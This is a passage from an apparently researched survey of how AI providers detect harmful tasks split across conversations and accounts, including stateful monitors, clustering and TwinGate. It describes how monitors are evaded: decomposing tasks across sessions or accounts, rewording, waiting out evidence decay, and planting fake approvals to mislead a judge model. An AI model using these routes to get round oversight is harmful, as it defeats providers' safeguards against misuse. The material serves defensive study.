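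When the probe's score is high, the system passes the exchange to a larger classifier and combines the two scores. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because each one leads only to a second check. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The full system used about a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier alone. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight questions.

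Pramod and colleagues allowed a 10% false positive rate in their retest, 200 times the 0.05% figure, which suggests that the research monitors are far from everyday use. The comparison is loose because one rate is measured per query and the other per whole record, and because real traffic contains far fewer borderline cases than a test set.

### Summaries and long transcripts

Another way to avoid rereading is to keep a running summary. At each turn, the monitor reads the summary and the new messages, gives a score and updates the summary. With a 300-token summary, the 50-turn conversation takes about 25,000 tokens of reading and 15,000 of writing. The total reading grows in proportion to the conversation's length.

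Shortening the text may also improve the monitor's judgement, because language models get worse at monitoring as transcripts grow. *Classifier Context Rot* reports that the recent models Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed subtly dangerous actions by a coding agent 2 to 30 times more often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Periodically reminding the monitor of its task helped somewhat. Most tests use much shorter transcripts, so they probably overstate how well monitors would do on long ones.

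Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, found the opposite error. They padded records of an agent making bank transfers and asked monitors to rate how suspicious each record was, from 1 to 5. When records exceeded 30,000 tokens, monitors that read the whole record could rate harmless records as more suspicious than harmful ones.

Yang and colleagues then split the work between two models. The first reads the record and extracts a ledger, a plain list of relevant facts such as who received which payment. The second sees only the ledger and gives the score. On records of more than 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given harmful and harmless records almost the same average score, but with the ledger the averages were more than 1.5 points apart for most types of violation.

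The ledger sometimes obscured violations. In one type, the agent split a forbidden transfer into several small payments, and the first model listed them so neutrally that the second did not always recognise the pattern. The researchers had also written separate instructions for each type of violation, telling the first model what to extract. A provider watching for every kind of misuse can't do this. The study concerns an agent's own misconduct, so it is only indirect evidence about users who split up a task.

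Another weakness of a running summary is that the monitor has to select what to keep before the user's later messages arrive. A question about a building's delivery schedule may seem too trivial to record at turn 3 but become important at turn 30, when the monitor can no longer recover it.

Pramod and colleagues tested a compromise on misuse by users. In one call, the monitor rereads the whole record and copies out the relevant passages, and in a second call it scores only those quotations. This monitor caught 93% of the harmful DecomposedHarm records and had the best timing. Quotations preserve the user's wording, and the monitor can still pick up a detail that seemed trivial earlier. But the method loses the savings of a running summary, because it rereads everything and makes two calls for each of the agent's messages.

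### Starting a new conversation

All of these monitors depend on the harmful task staying in one conversation. *TwinGate* (2026) describes the sequential monitor as following a user's requests "within a continuous session". When the user opens a new conversation, the transcript, summary and ledger are all empty.

If a user sends the seven requests of a typical DecomposedHarm agent task in separate conversations, the monitor receives seven transcripts, each containing one harmless-looking request. Agent monitors that score one context at a time have the same limit. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* calls them "structurally blind" to misuse that is visible only in aggregate.

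In the tests of TurnGate, a blocked answer ended the dialogue, but a real user can keep the earlier answers and ask for the missing piece in a new conversation. TurnGate would then receive one technical question with no history. People also open new conversations when they change the subject or a long session becomes slow, so doing this is not suspicious in itself.

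## Keeping a record of each account

A monitor can follow a task across conversations only if the provider keeps a record of the account between them. The most complete record is a log of every request and answer. By default, OpenAI keeps such logs for up to 30 days when customers use its models through their own software. But rereading a month of agent work after every request would cost far more than rereading one conversation. Researchers have therefore tested smaller records, such as the account's latest requests, its most suspicious requests, a written summary, or a list of the harmful capabilities the user has obtained.

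### Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

A monitor that remembers earlier requests and judges new ones in their light is called a stateful monitor. Brown and colleagues made their fifty biology questions for Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, their test of such monitors. The questions had to be too hard for weak models and unacceptable to safety-trained ones, since otherwise an attacker would have little reason to split them up. The researchers produced them in four steps:

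1. GPT-4.1 rewrote multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge relevant to weapons and hacking, to make them more dangerous.
2. Several strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer, which took the place of a check by experts.
3. Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet had to refuse the question.
4. Weak models had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs.

The fifty that passed every filter came from 4,800 candidates by the main text's count and 7,500 by an appendix's.

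The benchmark measures harm as misuse uplift, which is what a strong model adds for an attacker who already has a weak one:

uplift = share of tasks completed with the strong model − share completed by the weak model alone

The result depends heavily on which weak model the attacker uses. Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker's model in the main tests, by itself did little better than guessing, so help from GPT-5 made a clear difference. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, got 73% of the questions right both with and without GPT-5's help. Catching decomposition therefore matters most when the provider's model is much more capable than any model attackers can run themselves.

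To measure detectability, the researchers split their own refused questions and the original WMDP questions, which leading models answer, into subtasks. A detector had to tell from a single subtask which kind of question it came from. Llama Guard 3 ranked a random harmful subtask above a random harmless one 60% of the time, little better than guessing. After training on a fifth of the data, it reached 76%. On jailbreak prompts, it scored 71% before training and 89% after.

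Single-prompt detectors do badly because the evidence is in the combination of prompts. When one prompt in 100 was harmful, a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the harmful subtasks gave a precision of 1.5%, compared with 1% from flagging every prompt.

### A window of recent requests or a buffer of suspicious ones

Brown and colleagues then used the monitor to classify users instead of prompts. A rolling window keeps the user's latest requests and drops older ones. The researchers limited it to 30 requests, assuming the monitor could read about 32,000 tokens. Their alternative is a buffer that keeps the 30 highest-scoring requests, however old they are. The trained detector scores each request as it arrives, and a language model then reads the buffer and classifies the user as harmful or not.

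Suppose an account sends 400 requests, of which 10 are suspicious and evenly spread, one in every 40. On average, the last 30 requests include

30 × 10/400 = 0.75

suspicious ones. Because the suspicious requests are 40 apart, the window never holds two of them together. It holds one three quarters of the time and none the rest of the time. To contain all ten, it would have to hold 361 requests.

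A buffer of the 30 highest-scoring requests holds all ten as long as no more than 20 harmless requests score higher than any of them.

But well-made subtasks don't stand out that much. If the scores were random, each request would have a 30 in 400 chance of a place in the buffer, which would hold 0.75 suspicious requests on average, the same as the window. At the trained detector's 76% ranking accuracy, about 94 of the 390 harmless requests outscore the average suspicious one. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the buffer holds about three of the ten suspicious requests. Enlarging it to 100 requests raises that to about six, along with 94 harmless ones.

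In the experiments, each simulated user had between 10 and 400 earlier requests. Brown and colleagues report the window's precision and recall only as graphs. The window worked well when, for example, half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but it failed when the attacker mixed in enough harmless ones to fill it. The buffer worked better, but the gain depended on the model reading it. Llama-3-70B's ranking accuracy rose from 71% on single prompts to 86% on users, while the trained Llama Guard's rose only from 76% to 79%.

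The researchers also report precision at fixed levels of recall:

| Harmful share of requests | Single prompts, 90% recall | Buffer, 90% recall | Buffer, 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% | 17.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% | 18.8% |

At face value, the buffer keeps its precision however much the attacker dilutes the harmful requests, though more than four in five flags are still wrong. (The paper also lists a "false positive rate" for each entry, but those numbers are simply 1 minus the precision.)

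These figures are suspiciously steady. If one request in 4,000 is harmful and a user has sent at most 400, at least 90% of the harmful users have sent no harmful request. A monitor could catch 90% of the harmful users only by flagging almost everyone. Unless the researchers built these users differently from the main text's description, the buffer's precision mostly reflects how many of the simulated users were harmful. The comparison with single prompts is also uneven, because one column apparently counts prompts and the others count users. The rise in Llama-3-70B's ranking accuracy is better evidence for the buffer.

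### Reading or searching the whole log

Recent models can read a million tokens at once, so a provider no longer has to stop at 30 requests. But a monitor may still work better if it doesn't read everything. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for 26 attacks, each spread over dozens of sessions. Some were misuse by the user and others were prompt injections. The monitor caught 23 when it read the full log and 25 when it read a ranked buffer of up to 50 entries.

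In a harder version, another model reworded the most conspicuous sessions to look like authorised work. The monitor then caught 13 attacks with the full log and 19 with the buffer. With the full log, it also flagged 7 of 14 harmless scenarios that resembled attacks, compared with 3 with the buffer.

All the logs fitted easily into the model's context, so missing text does not explain the difference. Shorter input may not explain it either, because the paper lists only 22 to 40 messages per attack, which would all seem to fit in a buffer of 50, and because the monitor had different instructions when it read the buffer. With 26 attacks and one model, the test shows that a full log does not guarantee better detection, but it doesn't establish why.

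A provider can also keep the whole log and search it. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrieve the past requests most likely to serve the same aim as the new one, and a language model judges them together. An ordinary text search looks for similar wording and topics, so it can miss parts of one task that look unrelated. For example, questions about home printing and about resale websites might both serve a scheme to sell fake concert tickets. The researchers therefore trained a small search model to place requests from the same task close together.

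They tested it on reworded subtasks from the DecomposedHarm data. Llama 3.1 8B recognised 49.5% of the harmful cases with one retrieved request and 76.5% with five, while precision fell only from 92.9% to 91.2%. Search has an advantage over a buffer because the monitor doesn't have to decide in advance which requests will matter.

The method is less accurate when requests are similar than when there are many unrelated ones. Among 50,000 real user requests, the top search result belonged to the right task 96% of the time. That fell to 77% when the researchers added five similar requests from other tasks for each subtask. Liao and colleagues warn that a monitor could link unrelated past requests and infer a harmful purpose the user never had. The risk is probably highest for specialists, whose logs are full of similar technical questions. A searchable log also requires keeping a lot of sensitive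 text.

### Summaries

A summary takes up little space and can be kept after the original text is deleted. OpenAI introduced summaries of this kind in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A specially trained model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time. So far they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and the company says it may later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

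OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm, on tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a note can affect every later judgement of the account, and a reviewer can't correct the mistake if the provider has deleted the original conversation.

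The writer of a summary has to guess what will matter later, whether the summary is used within one conversation or across several. Summaries therefore work better for open signs of intent, such as a threat, than for subtasks that looked harmless when the user sent them.

### Tracking capabilities instead of intent

The case for tracking output instead of intent, as *Magnet* proposes, is that a user can easily invent an innocent purpose, but cannot so easily hide the result. The detector works in four steps:

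1. Experts list the components that each type of attack requires. For phishing, these might be a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions.
2. After each session, a language model reads only the agent's output and marks which components it contains.
3. The detector adds these marks to the account's inventory. A component stays in the inventory once the user has obtained it, and obtaining it again changes nothing.
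4. The detector flags the account when the inventory covers a set share of any attack's list.

Each session *j* gives a row of zeros and ones, *v*ⱼ, with one entry per component. The inventory is *V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₙ, where ∨ means that an entry of *V* is 1 if the same entry is 1 in any session's row. A reviewer can therefore see which components led to a flag.

The researchers created attacks in two domains, phishing and making an incendiary weapon, with nine models as the agent. They counted an attack as successful if it produced at least half of the items on a scoring list. On average, 18.7% of attacks succeeded when the attacker sent all the subtasks in one message, 26% when the attacker sent them one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a new session. Splitting up the work did not make Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4 more vulnerable.

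The detection test compared Magnet with two other methods on 336 cases. One was a monitor that judged each session separately, and the other used a buffer of the 20 most suspicious messages. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
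| Buffer of 20 messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Memory made a large difference, but its type mattered little. The percentages are consistent with a test of 168 attacks, of which Magnet caught 126 and the buffer caught 121. A difference of five attacks is too small to show that an inventory beats a buffer in general.

A second test copied one session's messages many times to crowd other evidence out of the buffer. With 25 copies, the buffer's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. But the results were erratic, and with 15 copies the buffer had higher recall than Magnet, at 71% against 62%. Repeating a session can't remove anything from an inventory, so the changes in Magnet's recall must come from inconsistent marking by the language model or from chance. Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any detector, unlike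 in Brown and colleagues' tests.

The harmless cases were easier to classify than many that a provider would see. They came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks, and included no security testers or chemists doing legitimate work. Brown and colleagues' harmless users asked about sensitive biology, which may be one reason their results are so much worse. Even Magnet's false positive rate, about 3.6% if half the cases were harmless, would be a problem in practice. If one account in 1,000 belonged to an attacker, only about 2% of flagged accounts would be attackers'.

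Magnet also detects only attacks that experts have already broken down into components. The paper suggests finding new breakdowns automatically but does not test this. Like the work of Brown and colleagues, it leaves patterns across accounts to other methods and assumes that the attacker stays on one account.

### Long histories and shared accounts

An inventory whose entries never expire becomes less reliable as the account gets older. Suppose an attack has five components, an account is flagged when its inventory contains at least three of them, and each harmless session has a 0.5% chance of adding any given component, through an error or ordinary work. If the additions are independent, the chance of a false flag is about 0.7% after 20 sessions. After 400 sessions, each component has an 87% chance of being in the inventory, and the chance of a false flag is 98%.

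The same arithmetic applies to shared accounts. If 20 colleagues each run 20 harmless sessions on one account, its record also contains 400 sessions. One colleague may have built a login page, another an email template and a third a web server, but none of them has all the parts of a phishing attack.

Providers can reduce this problem by asking business customers to label each request with a code for the person who made it. OpenAI calls this code a safety identifier, and Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that passes such codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The code can be a scrambled form of an email address, so the provider can keep a separate history for each person without learning anyone's name.

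The codes also limit how many people a flag affects. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a whole organisation can lose access to certain models over suspicious activity if it sends no codes. If it does send them, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. But OpenAI recommends the codes without requiring them, and it relies on the customer to assign them honestly. A reseller that wants to hide a user can give that person a new code for every request.

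### The honest expert

Keeping a separate history for each account doesn't help a security tester whose own work looks like an attack. Companies hire testers to send their staff fake phishing emails, which requires the same login pages and templates as a real attack. The longer the tester works, the more complete the account's inventory becomes. Magnet would correctly identify what this user can do, but a provider would be wrong to treat the flag as proof of bad intent.

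To tell attackers from authorised testers, the provider needs evidence on which the two groups differ, such as whose systems the user is targeting and whether the owner has agreed. Suppose 300 authorised testers and three attackers all complete the phishing list. About 1% of the flagged accounts then belong to attackers, and another month of login pages from both groups would not change that share.

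Some of that evidence is outside the log. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks may flag legitimate research, and offers trusted access, which gives users more freedom for sensitive work once they pass a review. A monitor should consider a tester's approval when interpreting the account's record, but the approval shouldn't erase the record, because someone could steal the account or use it for work the approval doesn't cover.

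### How fast old evidence should fade

Letting evidence expire protects experts and long-standing customers from an ever-growing record, but it also lets a patient attacker wait. One compromise is to reduce the weight of each item gradually. With a half-life of *H* days, an item that is *t* days old counts as

weight = 0.5^(*t*/*H*)

Suppose an attacker obtains five components, one every 30 days, and the monitor flags a total weight of 2.5 or more. With a half-life of 30 days, the total is 1.9 when the attacker obtains the last component, so the monitor misses the attack. With a half-life of 90 days, the total is 3.3 and the monitor flags it. The attacker could still stay below 2.5 by waiting 90 days between steps, but the attack would then take almost a year.

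A single half-life for all evidence would be crude. An ambiguous question is weak evidence and can fade within weeks. Evidence that a user obtained working malware should last longer, because the user still has the malware after the provider deletes the record. However, if the raw logs expire after 30 days, nobody can check older marks or summaries against the original text, which is a reason to treat an old mark as grounds for a closer look but not, on its own, for a ban.

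OpenAI uses both temporary and lasting records. According to OpenAI, a high volume of recent, potentially risky requests about cybersecurity or biology can trigger extra checks on everything an account asks of certain models. The checks end when recent activity no longer meets the criteria, but new risky activity extends them, so a specialist who does such work every day could face them indefinitely. A block on a safety identifier, which OpenAI reserves for violations it is highly confident about, does not expire, and the company says it currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier.

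## Finding one operation spread over many accounts

Keeping a record of each account helps little when one operation uses thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says they did this for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The average is about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might need. Closing such accounts one at a time also achieves little. According to Anthropic, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), commercial resellers replace each banned account with a new one, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

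An attacker can divide a single harmful task in the same way. If five accounts each obtain one component of a phishing attack, a detector such as *Magnet*, which keeps a separate inventory for each user ID, ends up with five inventories of one component each. The provider can instead look for requests with related content, regardless of who sent them. Anthropic's Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations, does this after users have their answers, but to stop an attack, a monitor has to find the group while the requests are still coming in.

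### The online stateful monitor

Davis Brown's research group, which had earlier written the fifty biology questions, built a monitor of this kind for hacking in May 2026. It sorts requests into clusters, which are groups with similar content, and collects weak evidence in each cluster until there is enough for a closer look. For every request, it goes through the same steps:

1. A first monitor scores how suspicious the request is in its own conversation, as an ordinary monitor would.
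2. A small model turns the request into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The software compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster and matches the request to the nearest one.
4. If the request is suspicious, the cluster stores an excerpt of the conversation with its score and a session number.
5. If the request or its cluster has gathered enough suspicious evidence, a second language model reads a summary of the cluster and its most suspicious excerpts. It then allows or denies the request.

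Suppose the first monitor denies requests that score 0.8 or more, and an attacker spreads six steps of a break-in, each scoring 0.3, over six accounts. An ordinary monitor lets all six through. If the steps fall into the same cluster, the stored excerpts can trigger a review, and the second model can read them together.

The researchers told the second model to treat related offensive steps from different sessions as strong evidence, and repetition within one session as weaker evidence. They also told it not to deny a request merely because the text mentions software flaws, security competitions or patches. They acknowledged in the instructions that the policy is deliberately strict and may block legitimate defensive work. That risk seems real, because students taking the same security course would also produce related steps in many different sessions.

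### Why the monitor does not compare every pair

The obvious way to find related conversations is to compare every pair, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* conversations. The 27,200 harmless conversations in the larger of the two tests described below would alone require about 370 million comparisons, and doubling the traffic would quadruple that number.

With clusters, the monitor compares each new request only with the cluster centres. If there were 500 clusters, sorting one request from each of the 27,200 conversations would take 13.6 million comparisons, about a twenty-seventh as many as comparing every pair. If the number of clusters stays the same, doubling the traffic only doubles the work. Each comparison also takes little computation, because the monitor compares two lists of numbers without running a language model. In the researchers' measurements, the monitor's memory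 use grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

The second model's review uses the most resources, but the monitor seldom needs it. The researchers report negligible extra delay for about 99% of user traffic. The remaining requests wait for the second model. This delay probably affects mostly people who do security work, since their requests are the most likely to be placed in a suspicious cluster.

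### The attack and the test traffic

To test the monitor, the researchers first had to build an attack that ordinary monitors would often miss. A supervisor model breaks a hacking task into small jobs and gives each one to a separate worker agent, which has no information about the other jobs. An ordinary monitor caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

The tasks came from security exercises such as those in Cybench, a public test in which an agent has to break into a practice system or recover a hidden piece of text. On ten hard Cybench tasks, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved none by itself. When it supervised GPT-5.2 workers and presented the jobs as ordinary engineering, it solved 23% with up to three workers, 37% with up to ten, and 20% with up to twenty, so splitting the work among more workers did not always help the attacker.

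GLM-5, a stronger open model, solved 90% of the tasks alone and the same share with help from GPT-5.2 workers given disguised jobs. As with the biology questions, an attacker whose own model is that strong gains little from using the provider's model.

The researchers mixed the attacks into simulated data-centre traffic, with 10 harmless conversations for every attack conversation in one test and 100 in the other. They compared the stateful monitor with a standard monitor that scores each conversation separately. They again counted a campaign as caught if at least one harmful request was denied.

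| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful, strict limit on false positives | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, same limit | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, looser limit | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, set to the same recall | 85.0% | 9.01% |

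At a false positive rate of 1.47%, memory across conversations raises recall by about 11 percentage points. At that rate, the monitor wrongly refuses someone in about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations. The test had only about 272 attack conversations, so most of the refused conversations would be harmless even if the monitor had refused every attack conversation.

The comparison at 85% recall is more favourable to the stateful monitor. By using clusters, it catches that share of campaigns while wrongly interrupting about 1,170 of the 27,200 conversations, compared with about 2,450 for the standard monitor. Either number would still be hard to defend in a commercial service.

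### How early the monitor stops an attack

A monitor prevents little harm if it catches a campaign only at the last step, so the researchers also measured time to detection, the number of harmful steps the attacker completes before the monitor denies one. The time is zero if the monitor denies the first harmful step, and it is the full length of the attack if the monitor never catches the campaign.

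With 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation, the stateful monitor scored 25.4 steps on this measure when set to 85.0% recall. The standard monitor scored 37.2 steps at a setting that caught 68.3% of campaigns. The stateful monitor's score is about a third lower, but part of that improvement comes from catching more campaigns. Each missed campaign counts at full length, so the difference doesn't mean that the stateful monitor stops the same attack twelve steps sooner.

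Twenty-five steps is also a long time. The researchers report that the monitor flags misuse before the attack reaches its most harmful stages. That is plausible for hacking, because an intruder usually has to explore a system before doing damage, but other kinds of misuse may not need long preparation. If a fraudster needs only five convincing letters, a monitor that takes more than five steps to gather evidence will flag the fraud too late.

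### Two months of deliberate attacks

The researchers also had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. The testers made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They tried to get GPT-5.2 to complete hacking exercises that it could solve but weaker models generally could not.

The testers had far more information than a real attacker would. A dashboard showed each request's suspicion score, the cluster it had joined and whether the monitor would block it. Testers could change the wording, see the effect and erase the monitor's memory at any time. But they could also work in isolated copies of the system, where their attempts probably made up most of the traffic. A real attacker's requests would be mixed with those of many harmless users, making the evidence harder to find.

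The exercise exposed two weaknesses. First, changes in names and vocabulary could make related requests look less alike, which split one attack across several neighbouring clusters, none of which quickly gathered enough evidence for a review. Second, ambiguous excerpts stayed in a cluster's memory too long and made new, harmless requests look suspicious, which raised the false positive rate.

In response, the researchers changed the algorithm. The final version matches a request to a set of related clusters instead of a single centre, so it can still bring together an attack split between neighbouring clusters. It also removes duplicate excerpts, ranks the rest by how suspicious they are, and gives the second model only the top of the list. These changes address the observed causes, but each has a drawback. For example, searching more clusters brings in more unrelated people, and a short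 list can leave out the harmless context that would explain a suspicious excerpt.

Some testers tried to deceive the second model by planting false approvals or fake monitor results in the text it would read. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions, or 82%. Any monitor that reads users' text can be attacked this way, and one that reads many users' text together gives an attacker more places to plant something. The monitor also caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within one conversation, though that is a small sample.

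The monitor was also good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers had not expected. People developing a jailbreak try many similar variants, often in new sessions and under new user IDs. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. But within one conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off.

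This fits the evidence that many multi-turn attacks depend on repeated attempts, which clustering can group together even when each one is in a new conversation. This may be the more useful result for a provider, since retrying takes much less skill than coordinating a team of agents. However, if a person's jailbreak works on the first attempt, there are no repeated attempts to group.

### From the simulation to a real service

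The test traffic was simulated and used security exercises in place of real crimes. An exercise has a definite solution and a limited number of sensible steps, so different attacks on it tend to resemble each other. Real intruders work on unfamiliar systems, wait for days between steps and do some of the work without the provider's model. The pieces of a fraud may have even less in common, since a fake company website, a cover letter and a tax form are about different things. A monitor that clusters requests by similar content may never group them together.

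Detection also gets harder as harmless traffic grows. The researchers report that the stateful monitor's advantage persists but narrows when the harmless background becomes very large. With 10 harmless conversations per attack conversation, the monitor caught up to 87.2% of campaigns at a false positive rate of about 3%. With 100, it caught 85.0% at a rate of 4.30%. Because the false positive rates differ, the figures in the table don't directly measure how much the advantage narrows.

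The likely reason is that harmless security work fills the clusters. Suppose the second model reads only the 20 most suspicious excerpts in each cluster. If an attack produces 10 suspicious excerpts and harmless users produce 4 that look just as suspicious, the model reads all 14. With ten times as much harmless traffic, harmless users would produce 40 such excerpts, and the model would read, on average, only 4 of the 10 from the attack.

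Large services probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation. A provider can improve the ratio by filtering out traffic unrelated to hacking, and the researchers say their method depends on this. But the filter has to keep the innocent-looking pieces of an attack, and the remaining traffic will contain a high share of honest security work.

### Matching requests by intent

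*TwinGate* addresses the worst case, in which the provider has no reliable account names, session numbers or internet addresses. All requests arrive in a single anonymous stream, with the pieces of an attack scattered among them in any order. The system has to recognise from the text alone that a new request serves the same harmful goal as an earlier one.

Ordinary embeddings, like ordinary text search, do poorly at this because the pieces of one task can be about different subjects. TwinGate's developers, like Liao and colleagues, therefore trained an encoder (a small model that produces embeddings) to place requests close together when they serve the same harmful goal.

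The developers collected 8,681 harmful goals, 250,625 harmless tasks and 603,842 unrelated harmless requests, and used 80% of them for training. Three language models split both the harmful goals and the harmless tasks into pieces, so the encoder could not learn to spot attacks by the style of the splitting. For each harmful piece *i*, training reduces the loss

*L*ᵢ = −average over *p* of log [ exp(*z*ᵢ·*z*ₚ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ᵢ·*z*ⱼ/*τ*) ]

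Here *z*ᵢ is the embedding of piece *i*, *p* runs over the other pieces of the same harmful goal, and *j* runs over everything in the training batch except *i*. The product *z*ᵢ·*z*ₚ is large when two embeddings are similar, and the constant *τ* controls how strongly small differences count. The loss falls when the embeddings of pieces of the same goal move closer together and all others move away from them.

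Harmless requests appear only in the denominator, so training pushes them away from the attacks without pulling them toward each other. When the developers treated harmless requests and attacks alike, performance fell sharply. They also included the complete harmful request in training, but not in the tests. Two pieces of that request may have nothing obvious in common, but each is related to the whole, so moving both toward the whole brings them closer to each other.

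In use, TwinGate stores two embeddings of every past request, one from the trained encoder and one from an ordinary encoder. If the ordinary embedding shows that a new request is nearly identical to an old one, the system repeats its old decision, which protects people who ask common questions. Otherwise, it finds the past request with the most similar intent and blocks the new one if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The first piece of an attack normally gets through because it has nothing earlier to match.

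### TwinGate's results

TwinGate was tested on harmful goals that had not appeared in its training. It blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of them, and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that read a window of recent requests reached similar recall only with a false positive rate above 10%.

In a test with one sequence of pieces per goal, the first block came on average at position 2.65, after the attacker had received one or two answers. Requiring three earlier matches before blocking, instead of one, lowered recall from 77% to 51%, so the developers kept the single-match rule. This rule catches attacks early, but one stranger's question can be enough to get another person's request blocked.

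The reported false positive rates do not show whether TwinGate or the online stateful monitor is better. TwinGate's rate is much lower than the monitor's 1.47%, but TwinGate's developers count requests and Brown's group counted conversations. If TwinGate wrongly blocks 0.2% of requests and the errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 20 requests has a 3.9% chance of at least one block. The two systems also faced different attacks, with single questions in one test and agents doing hacking exercises in the other.

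TwinGate is faster than monitors that use a language model to read each request. On four graphics cards, it handled more than 1,700 requests per second, compared with about 200 for monitors built on models of roughly seven billion parameters. It answered 99% of requests in under 300 milliseconds. Its checks can run while the main model processes the user's request, which hides most of the delay.

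Memory is a tighter limit. A 40-gigabyte card holds about six million past requests, or just under an hour of traffic at 1,700 requests per second. The developers reduced the problem by merging similar old requests. In a test where harmless traffic separated the pieces of each attack as widely as possible, performance held up when the store had room for only a quarter of all requests, but fell noticeably at 15%. With room for a quarter of requests, one card covers about four hours of traffic, so 30 days at the same rate would fill about 180 cards for each of the two sets of embeddings. A large provider could afford that, but it would also have to justify keeping the data.

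The developers then let an automated attacker adapt to the defence. The attacker achieved about 99% of its goals without TwinGate and about 9% with it. Rewording the requests raised the attacker's success rate to 16%. An attacker who had a copy of the trained encoder and optimised its text against it reached 18%. Trying more often did not help much, because each failed attempt also went into the store and made the next one easier to match. Repeated jailbreak attempts helped the online stateful monitor in a similar way.

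Another test checked whether an attacker could get other people blocked by filling the store with misleading requests. The false positive rate stayed at about 0.2%, even when the attacker knew what harmless users would ask.

### Harmless people who ask the same questions

The harmless requests in TwinGate's tests were easier to recognize as harmless than many real ones. They came from general collections of chats and instructions, and the developers discarded any that a safety classifier flagged, which removed many of the borderline questions that a nurse, a locksmith or a security tester might ask. The 0.2% rate therefore describes ordinary users better than it does people whose work involves questions an attacker might also ask.

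Bowen Sun, TwinGate's lead author, later helped test the harder case. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* uses 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked directly, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality. A monitor could wrongly block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The researchers tested the public version of TwinGate and their own adaptation of the online stateful monitor. At the settings chosen to meet both limits, neither monitor blocked anything, so every attack succeeded.

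No threshold on TwinGate's similarity scores was useful. After the researchers corrected several faults in how they had fed it text, every attack request and 99.96% of the harmless counterparts had a similarity of at least 0.999 to some earlier request. Settings that met only the 1% limit blocked between 43% and 63% of unrelated traffic. However, the developers had trained TwinGate on questions much shorter than these programming requests, which were typically more than 1,000 tokens long, so a version trained on longer text might do better.

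The result is weaker evidence about the online stateful monitor, because the adaptation used a judge with only two billion parameters and gave it only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the harmless counterparts opened with background text longer than that, so the excerpt almost never included the actual request. A stronger judge given the full text would probably recognise more of what people were asking for.

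Reading the requests more accurately would still not reveal who receives the answers. One attacker with six accounts can send the same requests in the same order as six strangers, and the study includes a proof that the two cases cannot always be distinguished from the text and the visible account data. Both monitors therefore work best where few harmless people need the same pieces. For a common programming job, they need some other sign that the accounts belong together.

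## When accounts cannot be linked to a person

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Bowen Sun and colleagues, August 2026) proves that one attacker with six accounts can look exactly like six strangers when the accounts share no name, payment card, internet address or other trace that the provider can check. Few real attackers are that careful, but some come close, and the proof helps identify the defences that could still work against them.

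### What the provider can link and who gets the answers

The argument depends on two ways of grouping the same requests. A linkable group is a set of requests that the provider can connect using its own records, such as everything sent from one account. An access coalition is a set of requests whose answers reach the same person or group. The provider sees only the linkable groups, even though the harm depends on the access coalitions.

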